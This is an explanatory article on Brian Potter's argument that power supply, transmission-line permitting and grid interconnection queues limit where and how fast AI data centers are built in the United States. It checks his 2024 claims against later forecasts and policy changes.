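# Brian Potter on grid connection, transmission lines and permits as limits on AI data centers in the United States

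## Why Potter says electricity limits where AI data centers can be built

A data center is a building that holds computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers that train and run AI models use so much electricity that the industry gives their size in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor) rather than in floor area. In the United States, a company can build one in a year or two, but the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply it often take longer. Brian Potter has argued since 2024 that this gap is making available electricity the "binding constraint" on American data centers, meaning that a shortage of it limits how fast they can be built, no matter how much money or how many chips a company has.

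Potter is a structural engineer who worked in construction for several years before joining a startup trying to make the industry more efficient. He told Substack in an interview that the inefficiencies proved very hard to fix, so he began reading about the history of earlier attempts. That reading led to his newsletter, Construction Physics. He is also a senior infrastructure fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which in June 2024 announced a series on AI infrastructure, *Compute in America* (2024). Potter wrote the first part, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), which deals mainly with engineering. His colleagues Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two parts, which contain most of the policy proposals, including the target of five-gigawatt clusters of AI chips within five years.

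### Where the power goes

The computers stand in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. Potter writes that in the early 2000s a rack might draw one kilowatt. By 2024 a typical rack in an ordinary company's data center drew up to 10 kilowatts, and one belonging to a "hyperscaler" (a firm with very large computing needs, such as Google or Meta) could draw 20 or more. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack built for AI, draws 120 kilowatts. All of this power ends up as heat, which has to leave the building as fast as the electricity comes in. Moving one kilowatt of heat takes about 120 cubic feet of air a minute, so a 100 MW site would need 12 million cubic feet a minute. Ordinary air cooling is no longer enough above around 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, so AI sites pipe liquid to the chips.

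Engineers measure the overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power its computers draw. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. The average for large data centers was about 2.5 in 2007, meaning each watt of computing needed another 1.5 watts for cooling, backup systems and other overhead. By 2024 the average was a little over 1.5, and Google had reached 1.1.

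A site with a 100 MW supply and a ratio of 1.1 has about 91 MW for computers, enough for about 760 racks of 120 kilowatts. Each rack holds 72 AI chips, for a total of about 55,000. At the 2007 ratio of 2.5, the same supply would leave 40 MW for computers and run fewer than half as many chips. OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, has a planned size of 1.2 GW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a November 2025 guide by the research group Epoch AI. On the same assumptions, Abilene would hold about 9,100 racks and 655,000 chips. In April 2026, 0.3 GW of it was running, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

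### The argument in four premises

Potter does not number his steps, but his case comes apart into four claims:

1. Single AI sites draw ever more power.
2. Gains in efficiency will not cancel that growth.
3. Utilities and power companies build supply more slowly than technology companies build data centers.
4. Available power therefore decides where companies build, and sometimes whether they build at all.

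Potter's claim that individual data centers are using much more power has held up very well. He wrote that nearly all data centers used less than 10 MW in the mid-2010s, while a large one in 2024 used 100 MW or more. The average data center was 25 MW in 2020, and those entering service in 2025 average nearly 80 MW, according to Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) figures cited by the University of Florida. Liu (2026) cites an industry tracker in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a survey for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The tracker lists more than 3,000 operating US sites totaling 49.2 GW, or about 16 MW each, and 400 under construction totaling 69.6 GW, or about 174 MW each. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

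### Can efficiency cancel the growth?

Skeptics have a good argument from history, which Potter himself presents. US data centers doubled their energy use between 2000 and 2007, but the total then stayed flat for about ten years, even as worldwide internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. A 2007 forecast that assumed electricity use would grow with traffic would have been far too high. Energy use stayed flat because data centers became more efficient. Operators used less power for cooling, better components wasted less in converting the grid's alternating current to the direct current that computers need, and newer machines drew less when idle. Chips also did more computation per unit of energy, an amount that doubled roughly every year and a half from 1970 to 2020.

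Potter replies that the largest of these savings can't be repeated. Lowering the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1 cuts the total power needed for a given amount of computing by 56 percent, while lowering it from 1.1 to a perfect 1 would save only another 9 percent. He accepts that chips will keep improving, though he expects Nvidia's new rack to deliver far less in practice than the 25-fold gain in its marketing. His main point is that demand is growing much faster than it did in the past. Internet traffic took ten years to grow by a factor of 20, whereas the computation used to train leading AI models was growing by a factor of four to seven every year.

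Later measurements mostly support him. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy efficient each year, but estimates that the power needed to train a leading model has still more than doubled annually. With computation growing fourfold a year and chips becoming 1.4 times as efficient, the power needed would almost triple each year if training runs stayed the same length.

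The comparison has a weakness, however, because internet traffic is a total for the whole network, while the four-to-sevenfold figure describes only the largest individual models. Those models can grow at that rate without the nation's data centers growing nearly as fast. Potter seems aware of this. He separates AI's effect on individual sites from its effect on total consumption, calls the total "more difficult to predict", and expects an outcome somewhere between the skeptics and the alarmists. His argument about individual sites assumes much less. An owner who replaces a 40-kilowatt AI rack with a 120-kilowatt one needs three times the power, even if the new rack does more work per watt.

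### What the forecasts became

Data centers' total electricity use did start climbing. In 2024 Potter relied on projections by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, that data centers worldwide would more than triple their consumption by 2030, to 4.5 percent of the world's electricity. In the United States, data centers used about 4.4 percent of electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory now expects them to use 11.8 percent in 2030. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in the laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, calculate that share from expected equipment shipments and the power each device draws. Their central estimate is 649 terawatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 74 GW, within a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. The result is most sensitive to the assumption about how hard AI servers work and how much power they draw when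 idle; raising it alone increases the total to 782 terawatt-hours.

Commercial forecasters predict higher demand and keep revising their figures. In July 2026, BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2035 to 194 GW, about two and a half times its projection of 15 months earlier (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). The firm's model based on chip numbers gives 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). Morgan Stanley expects 97 GW by 2028 and a shortfall of 33 GW even after companies install generators on their own sites, according to Liu. In 2025, Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in cheap and plentiful power, predicted that AI alone would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

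No single estimate of data center electricity demand deserves much confidence. The federal Energy Information Administration projects that data center servers will use 446 to 818 terawatt-hours in 2050, according to Construction Owners' *Data Center Power Demand Could Triple Share of Commercial Electricity Use* (2026). That range leaves out cooling, but it is still far below the commercial forecasts. Analysts also disagree about current use. SemiAnalysis had forecast that AI in the United States would grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW by 2026, and Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, call their firm's prediction very accurate. Epoch AI's guide, written less than two months earlier, had American AI data centers using about 5 GW. Potter was right that demand would grow, and if anything his sources were cautious for the United States,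 but a utility deciding whether to build a power plant needs a more precise forecast.

### Why utilities build more slowly

That uncertainty is a large part of the third premise. Utilities invest in power plants and substations for decades, so they wait until demand has grown and looks likely to last. A data center may not operate nearly that long. If its owner leaves or never builds it, the utility loses the customer it built the equipment for, and its other customers can end up paying. But data center companies can't wait for that certainty. Potter quotes an energy consultant who put the build cycle of a data center at one to two years and the availability of energy at "three years to none". Transmission lines, which carry bulk power over long distances, can take ten years, and new power plants wait in long queues for permission to connect.

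Utilities have reason to be wary of what customers tell them. S&P Global (2026) reports that PJM, which runs the grid in the Mid-Atlantic, lowered its near-term demand forecast because of a new process for vetting data center requests.

Contracts with a minimum payment are one way around the problem. When Potter wrote, a power company in Ohio had proposed that data centers pay for 90 percent of the electricity they request, whether they use it or not. Under that rule, an owner who requested 100 MW and used 60 would pay for 90. Duke Energy, another utility, had introduced minimum purchases. Such terms shift the risk that a data center goes unused from the utility to the company that requested the power, and they make it expensive to reserve power that may not be needed. They don't shorten construction, but they may persuade a utility to start building. Later, in February 2026, President Trump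 announced that Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies had pledged to pay more of the energy costs of data centers, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

### Power as the thing that picks the site

Potter's conclusion about location is the best supported of the four claims. In 2024 he pointed to places that had already blocked data centers. Singapore paused new ones from 2019 to 2022, Dublin has a moratorium until 2028, and a county in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, had just rejected an application for the first time, over concerns about power. He expected builders to move toward smaller cities with spare electricity.

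They can do so because distance from users matters fairly little for AI. Companies used to build near big cities so that data would reach users quickly. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds. That delay is tiny next to the roughly ten seconds a model took in 2025 to write a thousand-word answer. Goldman Sachs lists power availability among the primary factors in choosing a site. HEC Paris describes research that found planned data centers in only 136 US counties, about 4 percent of the total. Those counties have more than five times as much gas-fired generating capacity as the others, but their sun and wind are not significantly better. Builders are choosing places that already have firm power, which is available at any hour.

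Showing that electricity limits whether data centers get built is harder than showing that it limits where they get built. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will come online. But the obstacles Martucci describes include local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment, which would stop some projects even with unlimited electricity.

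### The case that the United States has enough power

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The group's own estimates give this view some support. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of US power generation, compared with 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's, and Epoch AI calls that demand large but manageable.

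The existing system also has spare capacity. S&P Global notes that over the past decade, coal plants and the more efficient type of gas plant ran at only 50 to 55 percent of their capacity on average. The grid has to be big enough for the hottest afternoons, so much of it goes unused for most of the year. A data center that agreed to cut its draw sharply for 1 to 5 percent of the time could use that spare capacity without adding to the peak. Potter, however, treats data center demand as more or less constant, with little room for shifting. Whether data centers can be flexible enough to use the spare capacity depends as much on what their owners will accept as on engineering.

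Then there is money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the revenue lost when a 1 GW data center opens a quarter late at about $10 billion, as Liu reports. Huang sells the chips and may be generous. Still, 1 GW running for a full quarter uses about 2.2 million megawatt-hours, which at an assumed price of $100 each costs around $220 million, or some 2 percent of that revenue. Companies in this position will pay several times the normal price for electricity if it arrives sooner, and high prices draw in supply. Texas offers an example. The peak output of solar plants on its grid rose from 4 GW to 29.8 GW between December 2020 and September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. (Solar is not firm power, and as the panels multiplied, the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93 to 39 percent of that in the dearest hour.)

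The grid fails at peak demand, so these annual averages don't show that Potter was mistaken.

Goldman Sachs expects data centers' share of peak summer demand to rise from 4.1 percent in 2025 to 8.5 percent in 2027. Howland (2026), in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*, reports that the consulting firm ICF expects 445 GW of new supply by 2030, mainly solar and storage, but finds no spare capacity for growth after 2027 in PJM or in ERCOT, the Texas grid. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) partly supports Potter. In its high-demand scenario, queues, permits and equipment backlogs keep substantial new generation from arriving by 2030, much as Potter would predict, but existing gas and coal plants run more to cover the demand.

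So the objection seriously weakens the claim that the country as a whole will run out of electricity, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a particular site may wait years for a connection. Works in Progress, which denies that there is an energy shortage, also says the problem is connecting data centers to the grid. Potter's own evidence tends to support this. He cites a data center owner who thought the United States was nearly "out of power" for new sites and blamed mainly a lack of transmission capacity.

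<!-- Typo for correction: in the paragraph on annual averages, "I would be easy" should read "It would be easy". -->

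## Transmission lines: why they take ten years and who can approve them

*How to Save America's Transmission System* (Potter, 2024) explains why transmission lines are so hard to build. Potter published it four months before his June 2024 essay, which applied the point to data centers. The earlier paper is about decarbonization, a switch to energy sources that emit no carbon dioxide, and makes no argument based on AI. It focuses on getting wind power from the Great Plains and solar power from the Southwest to distant cities.

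Utilities originally built long lines to make electricity cheap. Larger power plants were more efficient, and lines let several companies share one plant and even out their customers' peaks in demand. The inflation-adjusted price of electricity fell by nearly 60 percent between 1945 and 1965. Then making plants larger stopped bringing much further gain. Potter writes that electrical infrastructure has become increasingly difficult to build since the 1970s.

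### How one line comes to need so many approvals

Potter reports that a new transmission line takes ten years on average, and up to twenty in some cases. Most of that time goes to getting permits rather than construction.

States hold most of the siting authority, which is the power to approve a line's route and authorize its construction. A line that crosses four states therefore needs four approvals, and some states also require one from every county. By contrast, FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves the routes of interstate gas pipelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026).

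State officials often count only the benefits inside their own state, according to Potter. For example, a line might save customers at its far end $300 million, after construction costs, but do $20 million of damage to farmland and views in a state along the way. The country would gain $280 million, but that state's officials would count only the $20 million loss, and they could stop the line. Paying the state $21 million would leave everyone better off, but someone would need the authority to arrange the payment.

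The developer also needs the right to build on every parcel along the route. Potter's example is the Grain Belt Express, a planned line from Kansas to Indiana that needed approval from 1,700 landowners, many of whom were still holding out when he wrote. Getting that many owners to agree voluntarily is very unlikely. Even if each independently had a 99.9 percent chance of saying yes, the chance that all 1,700 would do so is about 18 percent. Developers can use eminent domain, the legal power to force a sale at a fair price, but that power usually comes with the state's approval, so a developer who is refused a state permit may also be unable to make holdouts sell.

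Grain Belt also lost federal support in July 2025, when the Department of Energy (DOE) canceled a conditional loan guarantee of $4.9 billion for the line. Large direct-current lines like it do sometimes get built. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Power Transmission 'Super-Highways' Moving Along* describes American projects at stages from planning and permitting to active construction.

Utilities have little reason to fight for approval of a long transmission line. They can earn a regulated return on a small line inside their own territory, and a long line from elsewhere may bring in cheaper power that competes with their own plants. Potter argues that these incentives favor small local projects over regional ones that would do more for the grid.

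### What the missing lines cost

When a line is full, cheap power can't reach some of the people who want it, so grid operators run a more expensive plant nearby instead. This extra expense is called the congestion cost, and *Transmission Congestion Costs in the U.S. RTOs*, a report on 2021, notes that customers ultimately pay it. Potter puts the national total at around $1 billion in 2002 (in 2023 dollars) and more than $13 billion in 2021.

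That increase is a real cost, but it doesn't measure the shortage of lines very well. Suppose a wind farm offers power at $16 a megawatt-hour while a gas plant in the city needs $46. If the line from the wind farm to the city is full and the city needs another 500 MW, it has to buy from the gas plant and pay $30 more for each megawatt-hour, or $15,000 an hour. If the price of gas then halves and the gas plant's costs fall with it to $23, the difference shrinks to $7 and the cost of congestion to $3,500 an hour, even though nobody has built a new line.

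After 2021, the last year in Potter's figures, congestion costs rose to a peak in 2022, when the war in Ukraine drove up gas prices, and fell in 2023 as gas became 56 percent cheaper on average, according to Grid Strategies' *2023 Transmission Congestion Report*. Costs in 2021 were also a record at the time. The thirteenfold rise in costs therefore doesn't show that the need for transmission grew by the same amount.

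Potter returned to the subject with better data in *What's Happening to Wholesale Electricity Prices?* (Construction Physics, September 2025). He examined wholesale prices at 17 trading hubs, which are points on the grid with a published price. Utilities pay these prices for bulk power, before adding the cost of local wires and other expenses. A widening price gap between hubs is a sign that transmission lines are filling up.

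Wholesale prices were flat or falling until 2020 and had nearly doubled by 2025, while consumer prices rose 35 percent, according to *What's Happening To Wholesale Electricity Prices?*, Slashdot's summary of the study. Price gaps between locations widened on most regional grids, especially PJM, New York and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the central plains. Potter concluded that transmission was becoming more of a bottleneck in most places. He thought rising wholesale prices were probably a major factor in consumers' bills, though California, where wholesale prices rose least, had some of the largest consumer price increases.

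None of this shows that data centers caused the rise. Prices peaked in 2022 at two to four times their 2020 level, before most of the AI building boom, and comparing prices across hubs can't separate the effect of data centers from that of other customers. In *Processing Power*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimated that effect with a model that finds the cheapest set of power plants able to meet demand each hour. They found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide, and by substantially more near large clusters. At the national average, a price that doubled from $30 to $60 would still have reached about $57 to $59 without data centers. But they expect a dramatic increase by 2028 if developers build the proposed data centers and run them heavily.

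The cheapest power in the study, at $16 to $17 a megawatt-hour, trades around Oklahoma and Kansas. Unlike the customers Potter first had in mind, such as cities, an AI data center can be built there, since distance from its users matters so little. This weakens the case for building long lines for AI but doesn't eliminate it. A low average price in a windy region doesn't help on a still evening, when a data center that runs at all hours needs either power from elsewhere or firm plants nearby.

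### The hard path and the soft path

Much of the 2024 paper is about whether the country should build long lines at all. Potter takes his terms from the physicist Amory Lovins, who in 1976 described two futures for American energy. The "hard path" meant large central power plants and high-voltage lines, which Lovins associated with subsidies and bailouts. The "soft path" meant small local technologies, such as rooftop solar panels, and buildings that waste less energy. Lovins favored the soft path and thought the country had to choose between them, because money spent on one was not available for the other.

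Potter's modern hard path would connect the whole country in a macrogrid, possibly with a new series of standardized nuclear plants. A grid larger than any storm can draw power from places the storm has missed. He thinks enough lines into Texas could have prevented the widespread blackouts there during Winter Storm Uri in 2021. His soft path includes batteries and payments to customers who shift their demand. Arizona utilities cut peak demand by 276 MW by raising the thermostat settings of more than 100,000 customers. That is useful, but it is less than a quarter of the 1.2 GW planned for the Abilene data center campus.

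He sees the paths as complementary. Batteries and flexible demand reduce how much power has to travel, but batteries still need lines to connect them. He argues that the country will need a lot of lines, whether they run 10 miles to nearby plants or 1,000 miles across several states.

A battery can sometimes replace a line, so Lovins's point about money needs a better answer than this. Take a city that uses 700 MW for 12 hours by day and 300 MW for 12 hours at night, and depends on a 500 MW line. By day it is 200 MW short. Ignoring losses, a large enough battery could charge from the line's spare 200 MW at night and cover the daytime gap, so the city would not need a second line. Potter came closer to this view in 2025, when he wrote that it wasn't clear how binding transmission limits would be as batteries spread.

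The same battery would not help a data center that draws a constant 700 MW, because the 500 MW line would be full at every hour, with no spare capacity for charging. The owner would have to accept less power, find a bigger line, or generate the rest on site. On-site power, which the industry calls behind-the-meter generation, is a soft-path idea in that the plant is next to the customer, but most people would not call hundreds of megawatts of gas turbines small.

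### The federal power that nobody has used

Potter's main remedy for the permit problem is to let FERC designate corridors for transmission lines and issue permits for building in them. Congress tried a version of this in 2005, giving FERC a "backstop" power to step in when a state held up a line. According to the Congressional Research Service, DOE first had to designate a National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor, an area where a shortage of lines was causing trouble. A developer then applied to the state, and FERC could issue a permit only if the state had "withheld approval for more than one year."

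Two court decisions left little of this power. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that a state that had rejected a line had not "withheld approval" under the law, so FERC could act only when a state had failed to decide. In 2011 another appeals court threw out DOE's first two corridors because the department had not consulted the states adequately.

Congress tried to fix FERC's power to approve transmission lines in the 2021 infrastructure law. Under the revised law, FERC can approve a line that a state has rejected if the project meets certain criteria, but it doesn't have to. FERC updated its rules to match in May 2024. DOE listed ten possible corridors that month and cut the list to three in December. It had designated none of them by April 2026, so FERC could not yet use this power.

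The U.S. Department of Energy then cancelled all three proposed corridors, announcing the decision on August 7 in *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026). One would have supported power supply in PJM, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, according to DiGangi (2026), in *DOE cancels 3 national transmission corridors, citing ‘Green New Scam’*. The others would have strengthened links between SPP and the Southwest and brought high-voltage lines to tribal areas that lack them.

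In 21 years, FERC has never used its backstop power to approve a line. Potter was right that courts had blocked the early attempts, but the later history also points to a weakness in his remedy. The power depends on a federal department choosing to act, so it can lapse when the administration changes. R Street Institute's *The 119th Congress's Grid Opportunity* notes that splitting the process between DOE and FERC also leads to duplicate environmental reviews, which a failed 2024 bill would have avoided by removing DOE.

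Congress has now gone further with a broad permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, 2026). The text that senators released in September set criteria for developers who want federal permits for lines and required planning between regions (Lala, *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, 2026). Both provisions are close to what Potter asked for. Even environmental groups that fought the bill call its transmission reforms vital (St. John, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, 2026).

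A transmission line proposed now would open around the end of 2036 if it took the average ten years. If it took five, it would open in late 2031, still after the dates in most of the forecasts that worry AI companies.

### Planning and paying across regions

A line has to be proposed before it can get a permit, and Potter also wants planners to look beyond their own regions and judge lines by their benefits to the whole grid. FERC has required neighboring regions to coordinate their plans since 2011, yet developers have built few lines between them. In May 2024, FERC ordered utilities to plan at least 20 years ahead within their regions, but the order largely didn't address lines between regions. PV Tech's *Removing the barriers to US transmission reform* calls these lines "incredibly difficult to build."

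Much of the difficulty is deciding who pays. Under FERC's rule, customers should pay roughly in proportion to what they gain. In practice, regulators decide who gains by looking at benefits that are easy to count, such as cheaper power for a particular utility. The benefits of a line that mainly prevents a blackout once in ten years are hard to assign to anyone, and a state that expects to pay for its neighbors' safety will object. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, said the cost-sharing provisions were probably the most important part of the 2026 bill (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*). Witnesses at a House hearing in May 2026 also generally favored federal guidelines for planning and cost sharing between regions, S&P Global reports.

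The amount of transmission capacity the country needs between regions is less certain than Potter's macrogrid suggests. In 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that another 35 GW would improve reliability in extreme conditions. Links between Texas and its neighbors made up 14 GW of that, which fits his argument about Winter Storm Uri. But 13 of the 23 regions in the study needed no additional capacity. The Congressional Research Service notes that the study left out the cost of the lines, and that new power plants or lower demand at critical hours could meet some of the same need. The study also covered only reliability, so it gives little indication of how much money more lines would save.

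### Permits or public opposition?

*Crossed Wires* (2024), a Salata Institute report by researchers at Harvard and MIT, attributes much of the delay to a lack of public acceptance rather than to the regulatory process itself. The researchers agree with Potter that building lines in a federal system is hard. But their first recommendation is that the national government set out a common vision of what a new grid would mean for the economy, health and society, so that people have a reason to want it.

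Potter's ten-year average can't settle the disagreement, because if a developer spends three years answering angry residents before a state commission, those years count as permitting time whichever side one blames. His examples fit the Harvard and MIT account fairly well. He mentions activists in Maine who spent years fighting a line that would carry hydroelectric power from Quebec, and says that transmission lines seem especially likely to provoke opposition. Both lawsuits that crippled the 2005 law, *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* and *California Wilderness Coalition v. U.S. Department of Energy*, are also named after conservation groups.

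Gas pipelines can be delayed for years even with federal approval. FERC approved the Mountain Valley Pipeline, from West Virginia to Virginia, in 2017, but opponents kept it in court for years. It entered service only in June 2024, after Congress passed a law ordering agencies to let it go ahead. A single federal permit would have removed the risk that one of four states would reject a transmission line like Grain Belt, but it would not have persuaded 1,700 landowners to support the line.

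Still, opposition matters more when the law gives more public bodies the power to refuse a line. A few hundred residents can't stop one unless a county board, a state commission or a judge can block it. Potter's remedies would remove some of these ways to block a line, while the Harvard and MIT researchers would try to reduce the number of people who want to use them. A developer who pays landowners and counties well at the start could lose less time than one who wins a federal permit and then spends five years defending it, even if the first approach may look slower.

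## Interconnection queues for power plants and for data centers

Power plants and data centers need permission to connect to the grid, even where a transmission line is already finished. Interconnection is the process by which a grid operator studies and approves new connections, and the projects waiting for approval make up the interconnection queue. Power plants and batteries that would supply the grid wait in one queue, while large loads, meaning single customers with very high demand such as AI data centers, wait in another. Potter writes mostly about the queue for power plants. His 2024 essay on data centers for the Institute for Progress mentions interconnection queues because they delay new generation.

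### How a power plant gets connected

The steps for connecting a power plant are much the same on every large American grid, and Chris Gillett describes them in Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). After a developer files a request, the grid operator runs a system impact study, which simulates power flows at peak demand with the new plant added. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator identifies the upgrades needed to prevent it and sends the developer a cost estimate. Almost 40 percent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 happened at this point. If the developer stays, the operator designs the physical hookup and quotes a second price. A developer who accepts it signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building.

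That last step has become much slower. Upgrades built in 2024 took an average of 35 months, up from 19 months in 2015, according to Berkeley Lab figures in NRDC's *Unlocking the Grid*. Many power plants take 18 months or less to build. A developer who started construction on the day of the agreement could have a finished plant idle for 17 months.

Withdrawals also disrupt projects further back in the queue. Suppose project A needs a new transformer. The operator includes that transformer in its model when it studies project B. If A then drops out, nobody builds the transformer, and the operator has to redo B's study. B may now have to pay for the transformer itself, which may make B drop out too.

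In an extreme case described by Gillett, a 242 MW wind project had an upgrade bill of $33.5 million, or about $138 per kilowatt. After the project was already operating, a restudy raised the bill to $99 million, or about $409 per kilowatt. If the wind farm cost $1,500 per kilowatt to build (an assumed round figure), the bill rose from 9 percent of that cost to 27 percent. According to the energy research group RMI, connection costs can drive developers to withdraw when they reach roughly 10 percent of a project's capital cost. The first bill was below that level, so the developer had reason to go ahead.

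Grid operators now reduce this problem by studying many projects together in a cluster and splitting the cost of shared upgrades among them, so one project dropping out matters less.

### Potter's figures against later data

In his 2024 transmission paper for the Institute for Progress, Potter wrote that the time needed for interconnection approval had doubled since 2005. If anything, this understated the increase, since Gillett reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In the regions that publish the dates, a typical project now takes more than five years to go from request to operation, according to Berkeley Lab's 2026 data, which the American Public Power Association summarized in July. Reaching a signed agreement, which is closer to what Potter meant by approval, took well over three years in 2025, up from about 34 months in 2023.

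Potter also wrote, correctly, that the queue held more capacity than all existing US power plants combined. The queue peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, when existing plants totaled about 1,300 GW, according to *Please Hold While the Operator Connects You* (Bassett, 2024). By the end of 2025 it had shrunk to 2,061 GW, including 749 GW of storage, which only returns power that other plants have generated. The remaining capacity, about 1,312 GW, was roughly the size of the existing fleet, and well over half of it was solar.

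Most of these projects will never be built, so the comparison matters less than it seems to. Potter says in a note that he expects only a small fraction of the queued storage projects to be built, and the same is true of the rest of the queue. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had withdrawn. At that rate, about 270 GW of today's queue would be built. Another estimate starts from the 536 GW of projects that already have a draft or signed agreement. More than 40 percent withdraw even after signing, which would leave at most about 320 GW.

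For the same reason, a shorter queue isn't necessarily good news. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025. S&P Global (2026) reports that California's grid operator alone has lost over 260 GW of projects that had applied since 2020, many of them speculative, after it began scoring applicants on readiness and on whether lines were available. Meanwhile, the queue for gas plants, the kind data center owners most want, grew 86 percent in 2025 to 253 GW. A later count by Interconnection.fyi, the lab's data partner, found 414 GW.

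Potter's figure for costs is harder to defend. He wrote that plants with approval to connect often face interconnection costs of 50 to 100 percent of the cost of the plant. Gorman, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues did find, in *Grid connection barriers to renewable energy deployment in the United States*, that interconnection costs more than doubled in a decade. But if developers start to give up at 10 percent, few plants with a bill of 50 percent can get built. For a plant costing $1,500 per kilowatt, Potter's range would mean $750 to $1,500 per kilowatt, while Gillett's extreme case reached $409. His range is probably closer to the estimates that lead developers to cancel projects than to what working plants pay.

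### How a delay for power plants becomes a shortage for data centers

Even after a data center's own interconnection study is finished and its substation is built, the region may have too few power plants to serve it on the hottest afternoon. PJM has the slowest queue in the country, according to Gillett. It holds auctions to pay power plants for promising to be available at peak demand. In the auction for 2025–26, the price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. A customer that needs 100 MW of capacity would pay about $9.9 million a year, up from about $1.1 million.

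Connecting 15 percent of PJM's queue would have supplied the 10 GW needed to keep prices near their earlier level, according to *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*, a bill summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. That amount isn't unrealistic, since 13 percent of queued capacity has historically been built, but it assumes that the delayed projects also had land, buyers and financing, which many queued projects lack. Later in 2025 the problem went beyond price, when PJM could not buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand.

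Owners of existing plants profit when new lines and plants are delayed. Resources for the Future's *Delaying Grid Buildout Could Cost Americans Billions, Endanger Health* estimates that these delays cost American and Canadian energy users tens of billions of dollars a year, and that energy producers keep more than half of that as profit.

Large loads also face delays. A data center of 100 MW or more can require new substations, rebuilt lines or a new high-voltage corridor, and some large loads in PJM have waited more than eight years, according to Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*. In October 2025, data centers asking to connect in Texas totaled 143.5 GW, while the grid's record total demand was 85.9 GW. Much of that 143.5 GW can't be real, since developers of both power plants and data centers have reason to apply in several places for one project.

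### Missing lines or a bad rule?

Potter attributes the long waits partly to a shortage of transmission lines. Gillett mostly blames the rule that operators study projects in the order developers applied and charge almost nothing for it. A sensible developer with one project and five possible sites applies for all five and later drops four, and each withdrawal may force the operator to redo another project's study. Kelly (2026), writing for the policy group ClearPath, adds that developers learn what an upgrade will cost and how long it will take only after they enter the queue.

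Gillett would auction places in small "fast-track clusters" that get quicker studies. A developer who knows about angry neighbors or endangered birds at a site would bid less, whereas an official scoring the application might never find out. But an auction favors companies with cash, and one that already owns plants nearby might bid just to keep a competitor out. The consultancy Grid Strategies warns that some methods of rationing places speed up projects but reduce fairness and open access. PJM and the Midwest have fast tracks without auctions, but the Council on Foreign Relations says these favor large incumbent companies, which mostly build fossil fuel plants.

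The second proposal is to let plants connect before the upgrades are finished, provided they shut down when the lines are full. Texas does this by default, an approach called "connect and manage". Texas added about 43 GW of generation between 2020 and 2024, while PJM, a grid twice the size, added 18 GW. Plants that reached construction in Texas in 2025 had taken 2.9 years on average, compared with more than seven in California and New York, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*.

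Other grids also let plants connect without guaranteed service, but 87 percent of requests by capacity are for guaranteed service. Outside Texas, a plant without it can't collect payments for being available at peak. PJM's price increase made those payments about nine times as large, so developers gain more by waiting for guaranteed service as the shortage worsens. The Senate bill would require operators to offer a basic service with quick connection and no guarantee, but it would not by itself remove the incentive to wait.

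Potter and Gillett partly agree. Potter's paper also calls for reform of the interconnection process, and Gillett cites a survey in which developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay. They disagree about how much a better rule could achieve without new lines. If Gillett is right, removing speculative projects should shorten the wait for the others even where nobody expands the grid. But if missing lines are the main cause of delay, the remaining projects will get their agreements sooner and then wait just as long for upgrades.

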